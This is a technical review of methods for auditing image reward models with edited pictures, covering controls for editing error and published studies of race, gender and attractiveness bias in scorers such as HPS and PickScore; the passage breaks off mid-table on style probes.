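| Picture | Score if errors do not accumulate | Score if errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| No-change edit | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Edited picture | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Round-trip edit | 5.06 | 5.12 |

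Subtracting the other scores from the edited picture's score gives three estimates of t.

| Comparison | If errors do not accumulate | If errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited − original | t + e = 0.16 | t + e = 0.16 |
| Edited − round trip | t = 0.10 | t − e = 0.04 |
| Edited − no-change | t = 0.10 | t = 0.10 |

RATE's round-trip comparison can be as far off as the single edit, but in the opposite direction. If e were 0.15 and accumulated over the round trip, the result would be −0.05, and the tester would conclude that smiles lower the score. The no-change comparison is right in both columns because each picture has gone through the tool once.

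A second editing pass may also add less to the score than the first. To check, the tester can apply the no-change edit twice. Suppose the score goes from 5.00 to 5.06 and then to 5.09. The round trip then scores 5.09 and the edited picture 5.16, which gives an estimated effect of 0.07 instead of 0.10. The tester can correct this by putting the edited picture through a no-change pass as well, which raises its score to 5.19. Both pictures have then had two passes, and the difference is 0.10 again.

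If the tester has only the original, the edited picture and the round trip, the true effect should lie between the two available estimates, which are 0.04 and 0.16 in the example where errors accumulate. This range holds only if the error is the same in both directions and the second pass adds between 0 and e.

The correction adds random error, because it compares two edited pictures and each editing pass varies randomly. Suppose the true effect varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each pass adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard deviation of the differences is then 0.18 when the tester compares against the original and 0.23 when the tester compares against a no-change edit. Using a no-change edit therefore requires about 1.7 times as many base pictures for the same precision. Averaging four no-change edits of each base picture, made with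 different starting noise, reduces this to about 1.2 times.

### Evidence on how errors accumulate

Research on generating counterfactual images already uses both kinds of control, although it measures changes in the picture rather than in a score. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three tests from the formal definition of a counterfactual:

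- *Composition*: setting a factor to the value it already has should return the same picture. The measure is the distance between the original and a no-change edit.
- *Reversibility*: changing a factor and changing it back should also return the same picture, provided that only one original could have led to the edited version. The measure is the distance between the original and a round-trip edit.
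- *Effectiveness*: the edited picture should have the requested value of the factor. A classifier usually judges this.

Repeating the first two tests several times on the same picture shows what kind of damage an editing tool does. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies the same tests to diffusion models, using the average difference between pixels as the distance. A tester auditing a scorer can use the difference in score instead, since a visible change may not affect the score and an invisible one may.

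Vishnubhatla and colleagues provide an example of accumulation. They edited brain scans to enlarge the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and measured the changes with LPIPS. This perceptual distance compares the features that a pretrained network finds in two pictures, and it is zero for identical pictures. One of their methods turns the scan into noise, a step called inversion, and then generates a new scan from that noise. The other moves directly from the old scan to the new one.

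| Measure | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Distance after the edit (median) | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| Distance after the edit and its reversal | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |

With inversion, reversing the edit left the scan much further from the original than the edit had, so a round-trip control using this method would add a large error of its own. The method without inversion returned the scan close to the original, but it made less than half of the requested change.

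Given these distances, a tester can't assume the second pass is harmless. They were measured on brain scans, though, so they don't show how much a reward model's score would change on a portrait.

### Errors that depend on the direction of the edit

Every comparison so far assumes the tool makes the same error whether it adds the factor, removes it or leaves it alone. Suppose instead that adding a smile contributes an error of e₊ = 0.06, removing one contributes e₋ = 0.02 and a no-change edit contributes e₀ = 0.01. The true effect is still 0.10.

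| Comparison | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited − original | t + e₊ | 0.16 |
| Edited − round trip, if the second error replaces the first | t + e₊ − e₋ | 0.14 |
| Edited − round trip, if errors accumulate | t − e₋ | 0.08 |
| Edited − no-change | t + e₊ − e₀ | 0.15 |

None of these gives 0.10.

A no-change edit is especially likely to underestimate the error of real edits, because an editor that receives no real request may simply return the picture. The method without inversion does this by design. At each step, it calculates the difference between the generator's predictions for the requested and existing attributes, then changes the picture by that difference. If the attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the picture doesn't change, apart from small compression losses. The control then shows almost no error, even if real edits with the same tool cause a lot.

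An unwanted change is even harder to detect when it moves with the intended one. Suppose that adding a smile also makes the face look younger, which adds 0.06 to the score, and that removing the smile makes the face look older again. The round trip returns to the original score of 5.00, and the no-change edit also scores 5.00. Comparing the smiling image with the original, the round-trip image or the no-change edit therefore gives 0.16 each time, which includes the 0.06 from looking younger. A round trip that restores the original score doesn't prove that the edit changed only the smile, because the second pass may have reversed the unwanted change too.

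The error in skin tone probably depends on the direction of the edit. If an editor tends to lighten skin, the error adds to an edit meant to lighten a sitter's skin and counteracts one meant to darken it. In Seo and colleagues' study, the amount of lightening also depended on the sitter's race, so an error estimated on portraits of White people can't be used to correct edits to portraits of Black people.

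The assumption that errors add can fail in a similar way. Suppose a smile's true effect on the score is 0.10, and smoother skin adds 0.06 to the score of an unsmiling face but only 0.02 to that of a smiling one. The no-change comparison then estimates the smile's effect as 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.06.

Testers can find unwanted changes by reaching the same result by different routes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one at a time with the same edits made together. For example, a tester could add a smile and then glasses, add them in the opposite order, and add both at once. The reward model should give all three pictures nearly the same score. If it doesn't, the editing tool's error depends on the route. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the edits are accurate, since all three routes may include the same error.

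Reducing unwanted changes during editing is often better than correcting for them afterwards. Seo and colleagues began each instruction with a description of the sitter's visible features, such as skin tone, hair and face shape. With the editor FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the rating of unwanted race change, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 1.23 for Indian portraits, but only 0.06 for White portraits because there was little to correct. The same description should go into every version of a picture, including the controls.

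### Edit strengths on both sides of zero

When a tool accepts numerical edit strengths, the tester can raise and lower the factor by equal amounts. This cancels out any damage that depends only on the size of the edit.

Let the score at edit strength a be

score(a) = s + t · a + D(|a|),

where s is the score of the original, t is now the effect per unit of strength, and D is the damage. Because D is the same at a and −a, it disappears from the difference:

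(score(a) − score(−a)) / 2a = t.

Suppose the original image scores s = 5.00, the true effect is t = 0.20 per unit of edit strength, and the unwanted changes from an edit of strength 0.5 in either direction lower the score by 0.08. The upward edit scores 5.00 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 5.02, and the downward edit scores 5.00 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 4.82. These scores differ by 0.20 over one unit of strength, which matches t. The upward edit alone would give an estimate of 0.04 per unit, and the downward edit alone would give 0.36.

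The two edited pictures also give an estimate of the damage from editing, since their average score is 4.92, or 0.08 below the original's. But the same drop would appear if the scorer gave higher scores to a moderate amount of the factor, so the tester has to examine the pictures to tell the two explanations apart.

Mannering and colleagues used random edit strengths that should average within about 0.03 of zero for each attribute, so damage that depends only on the size of the edit should have little effect on the direction of their correlations. The damage would still weaken the correlations by adding variation to the scores. Using exact pairs, such as −0.4 and 0.4 for the same face, would remove the remaining imbalance with no extra work.

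The method fails if editing in one direction does more damage than editing in the other. If damage lowers the score by 0.08 for the upward edit in the example but by only 0.02 for the downward edit, the scores are 5.02 and 4.88 and the estimate drops to 0.14. This could easily happen with faces, because a model trained on celebrity photographs has probably seen more attractive faces than unattractive ones and may draw them more cleanly. The method also doesn't remove the effect of attributes that change together, since youth would rise and fall along with attractiveness.

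### Measuring what the edit changed

The comparisons above estimate the total error but don't show where it comes from. Measuring the images directly can help identify the sources, though each measurement misses some unwanted changes.

| Measurement | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance, such as LPIPS | Most visible changes | Counts the requested change as well |
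| Face-recognition similarity | Loss of the sitter's identity | Ignores the background, and may fall when an age edit works as intended |
| Quality model trained on degraded pictures, such as ARNIQA | Blur, noise and compression | Doesn't detect a clean change of content |
| Attribute classifiers | Whether the target factor changed and other listed attributes stayed the same | Miss anything not on the list |

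When an edit is confined to one region, the tester can measure perceptual distance only outside that region. An aesthetic predictor is a poor choice of quality model because it may respond to the target factor itself, in which case the tester can't tell damage from the effect under study.

Under-editing is a problem here too. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a model that always returns the original has no error on the no-change and round-trip tests. Vishnubhatla and colleagues saw something close to this when they asked FlowEdit, an editor that works without inversion, to change whether a sitter was bald. The edited pictures were very close to the originals (LPIPS 0.049), but the edit had mostly not happened. A baldness classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier finds every requested value without false alarms, was only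 0.039.

Incomplete edits also shrink the estimated effect. If a tool makes only 47% of the requested change and the score rises by 0.05, the full change would raise it by about 0.11, assuming the score rises in proportion to the change. Testers should report the effect per unit of change achieved. They should also check the classifier that measures this change, because Monteiro and colleagues warn that classifiers can learn shortcuts when attributes are correlated. For example, a classifier for "attractive" that partly detects youth would count an edit as successful even if it mainly made the sitter younger.

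An editing tool can score well on both preservation and success and still have a serious fault. Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained one model that returned similar faces for many different originals. Neither measurement detected this, because the faces had the requested attribute and were no further from the originals than proper edits would be. Comparing the edited pictures with each other would have revealed it. If the distances between different sitters shrink sharply after editing, the tool is substituting similar faces instead of editing the original ones.

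Once the tester knows what else an edit changed, a code-based sweep can estimate how much that change affects the score. Suppose the edited pictures are 10% sharper than their no-change controls, and sharpening unedited pictures by 10% raises the score by 0.02. Sharpness then accounts for about 0.02 of the estimated effect. This is an approximation, because an editor may sharpen hair and skin differently from a formula, but it can show whether the side effect is large enough to worry about.

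Testers who discard bad edits should set the limits before looking at any reward scores, drop all versions of a base picture together, and report how many bases they dropped in each group. If an editor changes the identity of Indian sitters more often than that of White sitters, a strict identity filter will remove more Indian portraits, and the estimate will apply to a different population from the one the tester started with.

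### Repeating the test with other tools and pictures

A second editor is a useful check because its errors may differ from the first editor's. If one editor gives an effect of 0.16 and another gives 0.08, and random error is too small to explain the gap, at least one of them is off by 0.04 or more. The tester should then report the range instead of choosing the tidier result. Agreement is more reassuring the more the tools differ. Two instruction-based editors may have been trained on similar pictures and both make doctors look older, whereas a diffusion autoencoder and masked inpainting are less likely to share a fault.

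The wording of the editing instruction should also be varied. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested a method that edits real photographs through text prompts and found that success depended heavily on the wording of the prompts, including the one that describes the original picture. A probe that uses a single instruction may therefore measure a peculiarity of that instruction. Testing three or four phrasings of each request and reporting the results separately would show how much the wording matters.

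The tester can also repeat the test on unedited photographs, as Mannering and colleagues did for attractiveness. Both tests can still give the same false result if the same confounder affects them. If attractive celebrities are usually younger, a scorer that favours youth will give higher scores to attractive faces in unedited photographs, and an editor trained on those photographs will make faces younger whenever it makes them more attractive. The tester can check for this by comparing only photographs of people of similar age, and by removing the age component from the editing direction.

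## Probes of depicted people: race, gender and attractiveness

The two most detailed probes of image reward models both change the person in the picture. In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for matched pictures of people of different races and genders. In October 2026, Mannering and colleagues edited facial attributes one at a time and found that many scores rise with attractiveness. The gender and attractiveness biases probably have different origins, because links between gender and occupation also appear in scorers without preference training, while the preference for attractive faces appears mainly in scorers trained on people's choices.

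### Race in matched sets

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested CLIP, VQAScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (for which they cite the HPSv2 paper). They used the matched pictures in CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, with four families of prompts.

| Prompt family | What the words describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype content model | Warmth and competence | friendly, honest, skilled |
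| ABC model | Social status, political or religious outlook, and goodwill | wealthy, meek, liberal, traditional, dishonest |
| Descriptors from DALL-Eval, a test of image generators | Other labels for people | thug, terrorist, seductive, exotic |
| Occupations | Jobs | nurse, receptionist, handyman |

The first two families come from psychological research on stereotypes. The prompts, such as "A photo of a friendly person" and "A photo of a nurse", didn't specify race or gender, so under the no-change standard every version of a picture should get the same score.

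HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. Pictures of White people still ranked highest when the prompt was negative, such as "dishonest" or "emotional". PickScore, VQAScore and CLIP showed smaller differences, and CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last.

VQAScore ranked White people above Black people when the prompt was positive but, unlike HPS and ImageReward, below them when it was negative. These invented numbers illustrate why the difference matters. Each is the score of the White version of a picture minus the score of the Black version.

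| | "an honest person" | "a dishonest person" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer like HPS | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Scorer like VQAScore | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The first scorer would favour White faces whatever the prompt, while the second would favour White faces for "honest" and Black faces for "dishonest", a stereotype about character. Averaging over all prompts would hide the second bias completely, so a probe of race needs both positive and negative prompts and should report the results for each separately.

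The evidence is stronger for White people ranking first than for Asian people ranking last. PAIRS contains only Black and White people, so the evidence for the low ranking of Asian people comes only from the other two collections. Those rankings help to rule out the possibility that the scorers just give lighter pictures higher scores, since pictures of Black people would then probably rank last.

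Image quality is harder to rule out. The generators behind all three collections may draw White faces more cleanly because they learned from more of them, and a scorer that responded only to quality would rank White people first. Abdel Magid and colleagues don't report a comparison of image quality between racial groups. Running a quality model such as ARNIQA on every version would be an easy first check. The collections agree even though their makers used different generators and editing methods, which is some evidence against this explanation, but those generators could share the same weakness.

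Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that race has no well-defined counterfactual. An editing tool can't change ancestry, social classification or how people identify themselves. The measured effect is therefore the effect of changing a combination of visible traits, such as skin tone, hair and facial features, and another dataset might combine them differently.

A tester who wants to predict whether a filter will discard more pictures of Black people needs the combined effect of skin tone, hair and facial features, but finding out what the scorer responds to would require changing each of these separately. Even skin tone is difficult to isolate. When Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using it to classify people in generated pictures, they found that the estimates were very sensitive to lighting.

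The source of the racial ranking is also unclear. PickScore and HPS both started from CLIP-H, but PickScore's racial differences were smaller, which suggests that preference training contributed to HPS's ranking. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found racial and gender preferences in the training data of both models. HPS and ImageReward also both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection, which might help explain their similar rankings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

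### Gender and occupation

Gender affected scores most under occupation prompts. For each scorer, Abdel Magid and colleagues listed the 30 prompts with the largest score differences between men and women. On average, 27.4 of the 30 were occupations. For the interaction between race and gender, the average was 23.4.

These counts are less striking if most of the prompts were occupations. The stereotype families contain 39 different adjectives, and SocialCounterfactuals covers 260 occupations. If the test used all 260, occupations would fill about 26 of the top 30 places by chance, or somewhat fewer once the DALL-Eval descriptors are included. Comparing the average effect of an occupation prompt with that of an adjective prompt would avoid this problem.

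The direction of the gaps is better evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gaps with US Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures and found that scores tended to favour men in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated jobs. The number of occupations tested can't produce that pattern.

The pattern was also lopsided. In a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, men still scored higher, but the reverse didn't happen in occupations where most workers are men. A general advantage for men, added to the occupational pattern, would explain this. Suppose the score gap, women minus men, is

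gap = 0.5 × (share of women in the job − 0.47) − 0.1,

where 0.47 is roughly women's share of all US employment. Without the last term, women would lead in any job where their share was above 47%. With it, they lead only above 67%, so men still lead in a job where 60% of workers are women.

A picture of a male nurse matches the prompt "a photo of a nurse" as well as a picture of a female nurse does. The gaps could be defended as realistic because most nurses in the United States are women, but a scorer that rates the male nurse lower is using gender as a proxy for the person's job. If a developer uses that scorer to choose pictures, the results may be more stereotyped than the real workforce, since picking the higher-scored picture each time could turn a small advantage for women into a set of nurses with no men.

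The occupational pattern also appears in CLIP and VQAScore, so it probably doesn't come mainly from preference training. A more likely source is captioned web images, where the word "nurse" appears more often with women and "handyman" with men. Preference training could still strengthen or weaken the pattern, and comparing a human preference model with the exact model it started from would show which.

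Occupation effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace, either because uniforms and backgrounds reduce the influence of gender or because the scores vary more. The results for other prompts favour the first explanation. In SocialCounterfactuals, the largest racial gaps often came from words about beliefs, low status or threat, such as "liberal", "poor" and "terrorist". Context can change which prompts have the largest effects, because a uniform helps to identify a nurse but doesn't show whether someone is liberal. Standardising all the scores from one scorer and dataset together can't change that ranking.

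The comparison is still confounded because the two collections contain different people, and in SocialCounterfactuals each occupation prompt was paired only with pictures of that occupation. A better test would use masked inpainting to add a uniform to half of the CausalFace pictures without changing the faces, then check whether the gender gap shrinks.

### Attractiveness in edited portraits

The table gives the correlation between edits to "attractive" and the scores of the portraits that Mannering and colleagues edited, along with the strongest correlation for any other attribute.

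| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | not in the top five | Blond hair, 0.37 |
| CLIP | not in the top five | Heavy makeup, −0.33 |

"Attractive" ranked first for four of the five human preference models, though MPS had a near tie. It ranked fourth for ImageReward. A correlation of 0.64 means edit strength accounts for about 41% of the variation in PickScore's scores for these pictures. The rest comes from differences between the original faces and from side effects of editing.

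The exact order of the attributes is less certain. If the 400 pictures per attribute are treated as independent, chance could produce a gap of about 0.09 between two correlations of this size. HPSv2.1's lead of 0.10 is just above that, and PickScore's 0.08 is just below. The leads for HPSv3 and MPS are much too small to be reliable. The stronger evidence is that several models trained on different preference datasets gave high scores to the same kind of face, while CLIP and the LAION predictor did not.

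Some other attributes had effects close to that of "attractive", which also raises the question of what the edit changed. PickScore's scores rose with youth, an oval face, arched eyebrows and lipstick, and HPSv2.1's fell for chubby faces. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may alter image quality and attributes correlated with attractiveness, so they can't establish that attractiveness alone causes the higher scores.

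Holding apparent age fixed would remove one of these influences. But some features, such as clear skin, may be part of what people mean by attractiveness, so holding all such features fixed would leave little to test.

The results also show that attractiveness doesn't explain the racial rankings. PickScore responded strongly to attractiveness but showed only small racial differences. ImageReward responded less to attractiveness but consistently ranked White people first. If the racial gaps were mostly a side effect of a preference for attractive faces, PickScore should have shown larger gaps than ImageReward. This comparison spans two studies with different faces and statistics, so running both probes on the same pictures would be worthwhile.

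ImageReward's strongest correlation, −0.39 for "narrow eyes", deserves a follow-up because ImageReward also ranked Asian people lowest. The two findings may be unrelated, since the label could include people who are squinting or smiling. A first step would be to repeat the edit separately on portraits of Asian and White people.

### The checks on real photographs

Mannering and colleagues checked HPSv3 on two datasets of unedited photographs. SCUT-FBP5500 has beauty ratings from 1 to 5, while CelebA-HQ only has labels for whether each face is attractive. HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings in the first dataset and with the labels in the second.

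A correlation of 0.35 is a moderate effect. If half of the CelebA-HQ photographs carry the "attractive" label, their average score is about 0.75 standard deviations above that of the rest. If the scores are also roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen photograph with the label would outscore one without it about 70% of the time.

Other differences between the photographs may contribute to the correlation, since photographs of attractive people may have better lighting, more professional makeup or younger subjects. Two datasets with different labels gave the same correlation, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset, but a difference common to both, such as age, could still explain it.

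The attribute regression on CelebA-HQ photographs addresses part of this. "Attractive" stayed in the model far longer than the runner-up, "wearing hat", and "oval face", "5 o'clock shadow" and "bushy eyebrows" lasted no longer than "wearing hat". The first-place ranking adds little information beyond the correlation with the score, because when attributes are standardised, the one with the highest correlation drops out last. The gap to second place is more informative, because it shows that once "attractive" is in the model, none of the other labelled attributes, including youth and makeup, improves the prediction much.

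That could mean that HPSv3 responds to attractiveness as a whole, or that the "attractive" label summarises several smaller influences better than any one of them does. The labels also leave out lighting and camera quality, so the regression can't remove their effects.

### What people preferred

To test whether human raters share this bias, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ. Some participants ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

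The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which removes the difference in quality between real and generated pictures. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive the participant had rated the higher-ranked photograph than the other, averaged over all 20 sets. The average difference was reliably above zero for both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006). People also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, but the evidence was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect.

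These p-values don't measure how large the preference was, but a simulated leaderboard gives a rough idea. Mannering and colleagues treated the real and generated faces as two competing teams and calculated Elo ratings from the same participants' answers.

| Average attractiveness, real and generated | Elo rating, real and generated | Implied win rate for real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 34.1 and 67.9 | 1438 and 1562 | 33% |
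| 63.5 and 53.7 | 1506 and 1494 | 52% |

Real photographs lost heavily when they showed much less attractive people and won narrowly when they showed slightly more attractive ones. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of these two results suggests that 10 extra points of attractiveness raise a picture's odds of winning by about 20%. At equal attractiveness, the real photograph would win about 47% of the time, so people hardly distinguished between real and generated faces. Two results are too few to test whether the relationship is linear, and Mannering and colleagues describe these match-ups as constructed scenarios that don't measure the distortion in any actual leaderboard.

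The study has other limits, most of which Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it more attractive to be consistent. Having one group rate the faces and another rank them would easily avoid this. The photographs in each set showed different people, so they weren't matched and could differ in lighting or expression. The researchers checked that none of the real photographs carried CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but smaller differences in quality could remain.

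### Whether the scorers inherited the preference

The human study makes it plausible that reward models inherit a preference for attractive faces from annotators. If annotators choose images with attractive faces more often, training raises the scores of images with the features those faces share. A model that predicted human preferences perfectly would then favour attractive faces too, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't remove the preference.

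Two other findings fit this account. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP, although several human preference models started from a version of CLIP. The preference for attractiveness was also weakest in ImageReward, whose instructions emphasised fidelity more than personal taste. Similarly, in the human study, the fidelity instruction produced a weaker preference than the aesthetic one.

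The comparison with ImageReward is weak evidence about the instructions, though, because ImageReward is only one model and its training pictures, backbone and annotators also differed from those of the other models. The LAION predictor complicates the account too, because it was trained on people's ratings of pictures, yet attractiveness wasn't among its five strongest correlates. Most of those ratings were contest votes on photographs. People may favour attractive faces less when judging a photographer's skill, or the contests may have contained too few portraits to affect the predictor.

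A more direct test would be to take pairs from the preference datasets in which both pictures show a face and check how often the more attractive face won. If it won 60% of the time in PickScore's data but only 52% in ImageReward's, inheritance would be a much stronger explanation. Training the same backbone on each dataset would then show whether the data alone reproduces the difference between the two scorers. Mannering and colleagues didn't run either test.

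### Which other audits used matched pairs

Three other studies tested how scorers rate images of people. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) edited pictures to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion. *From Preferences to Prejudice* generated new pictures from prompts that named different ethnicities and genders. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that the LAION predictor rated above a threshold with the captions of images it rated below.

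| Study | What differs between the pictures | Matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Race and gender | Yes, with some off-target changes |
| Mannering and colleagues, edited portraits | One facial attribute at a time | Yes, with some off-target changes |
| Mannering and colleagues, real photographs and human study | Attractiveness, as labelled or rated | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Age, race, gender, nationality and religion | Yes, through editing |
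| *From Preferences to Prejudice* | Ethnicity and gender named in the generator's prompt | No, separate generations |
| Taylor and colleagues | Words in the captions | No |

*From Preferences to Prejudice* used FLUX to generate images of people doing everyday things such as baking. It describes the benchmark as isolating the scorers' preferences from the generator's artefacts, but separately generated images can't do that, because FLUX may also give one group brighter kitchens or sharper faces.

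### The bias test in MJ-Bench

Chen and colleagues covered 80 occupations and 60 university subjects. For each occupation, they combined three ages, six races, three genders, five nationalities and four religions, which gave 1,080 versions. They expected an unbiased scorer to give every version the same score.

Nationality and religion are even harder to edit than race. A British person and an American don't look different, so an editor asked to change one into the other must either add a stereotype, such as a flag, or do nothing. Religion is usually visible only through clothing or symbols. The test therefore measures the reward model's response to whatever sign of nationality or religion the editor added.

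Another problem was that the vision-language models were instructed to judge how likely it was that the person in the picture had the stated occupation. For a job held mostly by women, an honest answer would depend on the person's gender, but Chen and colleagues counted such a difference as bias. Scorers such as PickScore don't answer questions, so they received the occupation description and returned their usual score.

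The test has three measures, all reported as percentages, with higher values meaning less bias. The first, accuracy, is the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The other two describe the spread of the n scores s₁ to sₙ, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

dispersion score = 1 − σ / μ

equality score = 1 − Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²μ), summed over all ordered pairs i, j.

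The second formula subtracts the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, from 1. Calculating the coefficient involves dividing by the mean, which makes sense for incomes because they have a natural zero, unlike scores from human preference models. Chen and colleagues first rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, so zero is just the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores and has no special meaning.

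For example, two versions of a picture with rescaled scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have a dispersion score of 80% and an equality score of 90%. If the scores are 0.0 and 0.2, the gap is the same, but the dispersion score falls to 0% and the equality score to 50%. If the mean is negative, the formulas can give values above 100%. These two measures are therefore a poor basis for comparing scorers.

Accuracy avoids that problem but depends on how widely a scorer spreads its scores. The MJ-Bench results for image quality can be used to check this. Scorers compared clean pictures with blurred or distorted versions, and Chen and colleagues reported accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties left out. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate share of pairs that were not ties.

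| Scorer | Accuracy on the bias test | Approximate share of ties on the quality test |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-v2, an image–text model | 68.7% | 79% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 61.4% | 25% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 50% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 28% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 22% |
| PickScore | 31.0% | 6% |

A scorer that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect result on the bias test. Scorers that often gave clean and damaged pictures nearly equal scores also tended to look less biased, with the LAION predictor as the main exception. BLIP-v2 had the highest accuracy on the bias test, but it scored most clean and damaged pictures nearly the same. When their scores differed more clearly, it was right only 36.5% of the time. PickScore looked the most biased, but it usually gives pictures widely different scores, whatever the difference between them.

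The results therefore show that these scorers respond to the edits, but they are weak evidence about which scorer is most biased. Dividing each demographic gap by the same scorer's average gap between clean and damaged pictures would make the comparison fairer and easier to interpret. For instance, it could show that changing a person's race moves the score a quarter as much as blurring the picture does.

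A summary number of this kind also does not show the direction of the bias, so a scorer that always favours White men could get the same result as one that always favours Black women. The conference version of the benchmark, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), covers six areas instead of four, still including bias. Its abstract repeats the finding that vision-language models give more accurate feedback on bias than smaller scorers do, but the problems with the measures make that comparison uncertain too.

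### The audit of the LAION predictor

Taylor and colleagues asked which images the LAION aesthetic predictor lets through. For each word about identity, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))],

where a high score means at least 6.5. A PMI of zero means that the word appears above the threshold as often as expected by chance. The value was highest for words meaning "woman" or "women", which appeared in 15,706 captions above the threshold, or about 2.5% of the roughly 625,000 images there. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more common than expected above the threshold, while captions mentioning Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less common.

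PMI alone can hide how rare a group is. The search terms "white" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, so each appeared about 40–50% as often as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. But "white" appeared in 9,617 captions above the threshold, and the Latino terms in only 26. The search for "white" would also have matched white dresses and white houses, which makes it a poor measure of race. "Transgender" appeared nine times, and "non-binary" did not appear.

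The audit also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those came from the departments for African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western and Japanese art, but note that the predictor also seems to favour flat, realistic pictures over objects. The type of object probably explains much of the gap, since only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached the threshold, and none of the Greek and Roman images did.

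Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39% of a collection of 81,444 mostly Western artworks but 73% of those scoring at least 6.5. Abstract paintings scored much lower. Taylor and colleagues connect the high scores for captions mentioning women with the male gaze, the tendency of Western art to show women for the pleasure of male viewers. The results for nudes don't fit that explanation well, because only 0.2% of nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with about 4.9% of portraits.

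Unlike the other studies, this one also traced who rated the training images. Besides the photography contest votes, the predictor learned from two sets of ratings. One came from 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and the other came from only 18 people. LAION's founder chose how to combine the datasets according to personal taste. These facts make it plausible that the predictor reflects a narrow taste, but they don't show that any particular group of raters caused the pattern in the captions.

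Unlike the audit, the edited portraits provide matched comparisons. The five attributes that affected the LAION predictor most were blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose (0.35), earrings (0.34) and arched eyebrows (0.32), which raised scores, and a moustache (−0.31), which lowered them. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these attributes, but all five seem to point in a similar direction, since most of the changes that raised scores make a face look more conventionally feminine. This fits the caption results. "Male" wasn't among the five strongest correlates, so its correlation was probably no stronger than 0.31 in either direction. CLIP's scores showed the opposite tendency, falling with heavy makeup and lipstick and rising with "male" (0.28). Since the LAION predictor uses CLIP's image features, its higher scores for feminine features probably come from the ratings or from the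 layers trained on them.

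## Probes of style and emotion

Some prompts ask for a blurred, gloomy or ugly picture. If a scorer gives such a picture a low score, it may not have used the prompt, or its preference for conventional pictures may have outweighed the prompt's effect. A tester needs a second prompt as well as a second picture to tell these two cases apart.

### Two pictures under two prompts

Let c be a conventional picture and u a picture with an unusual look. Let p be a plain prompt, and q a prompt that asks for the unusual look. In a crossed design, the tester scores both pictures under both prompts and compares the pictures within each prompt:

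gap under p = r(u, p) − r(c, p)

gap under q = r(u, q) − r(c, q).

The scorer's response to the prompt is the gap between the two pictures' scores under q minus the gap under p. Its general preference for the conventional picture is that picture's score minus the other's, averaged over the two prompts. Anything that raises both pictures' scores equally under one prompt, such as the prompt's length, cancels out.

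Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, used this design to test reward models on prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures. Their published data, *aas benchmark 2*, include all four scores for each pair. In one pair, the plain prompt describes a man sitting on snow with a snowboard, and the other prompt adds warped limbs, clashing colours and a dark, jarring look. HPSv3 gave these scores:

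| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional picture | 10.35 | 12.14 |
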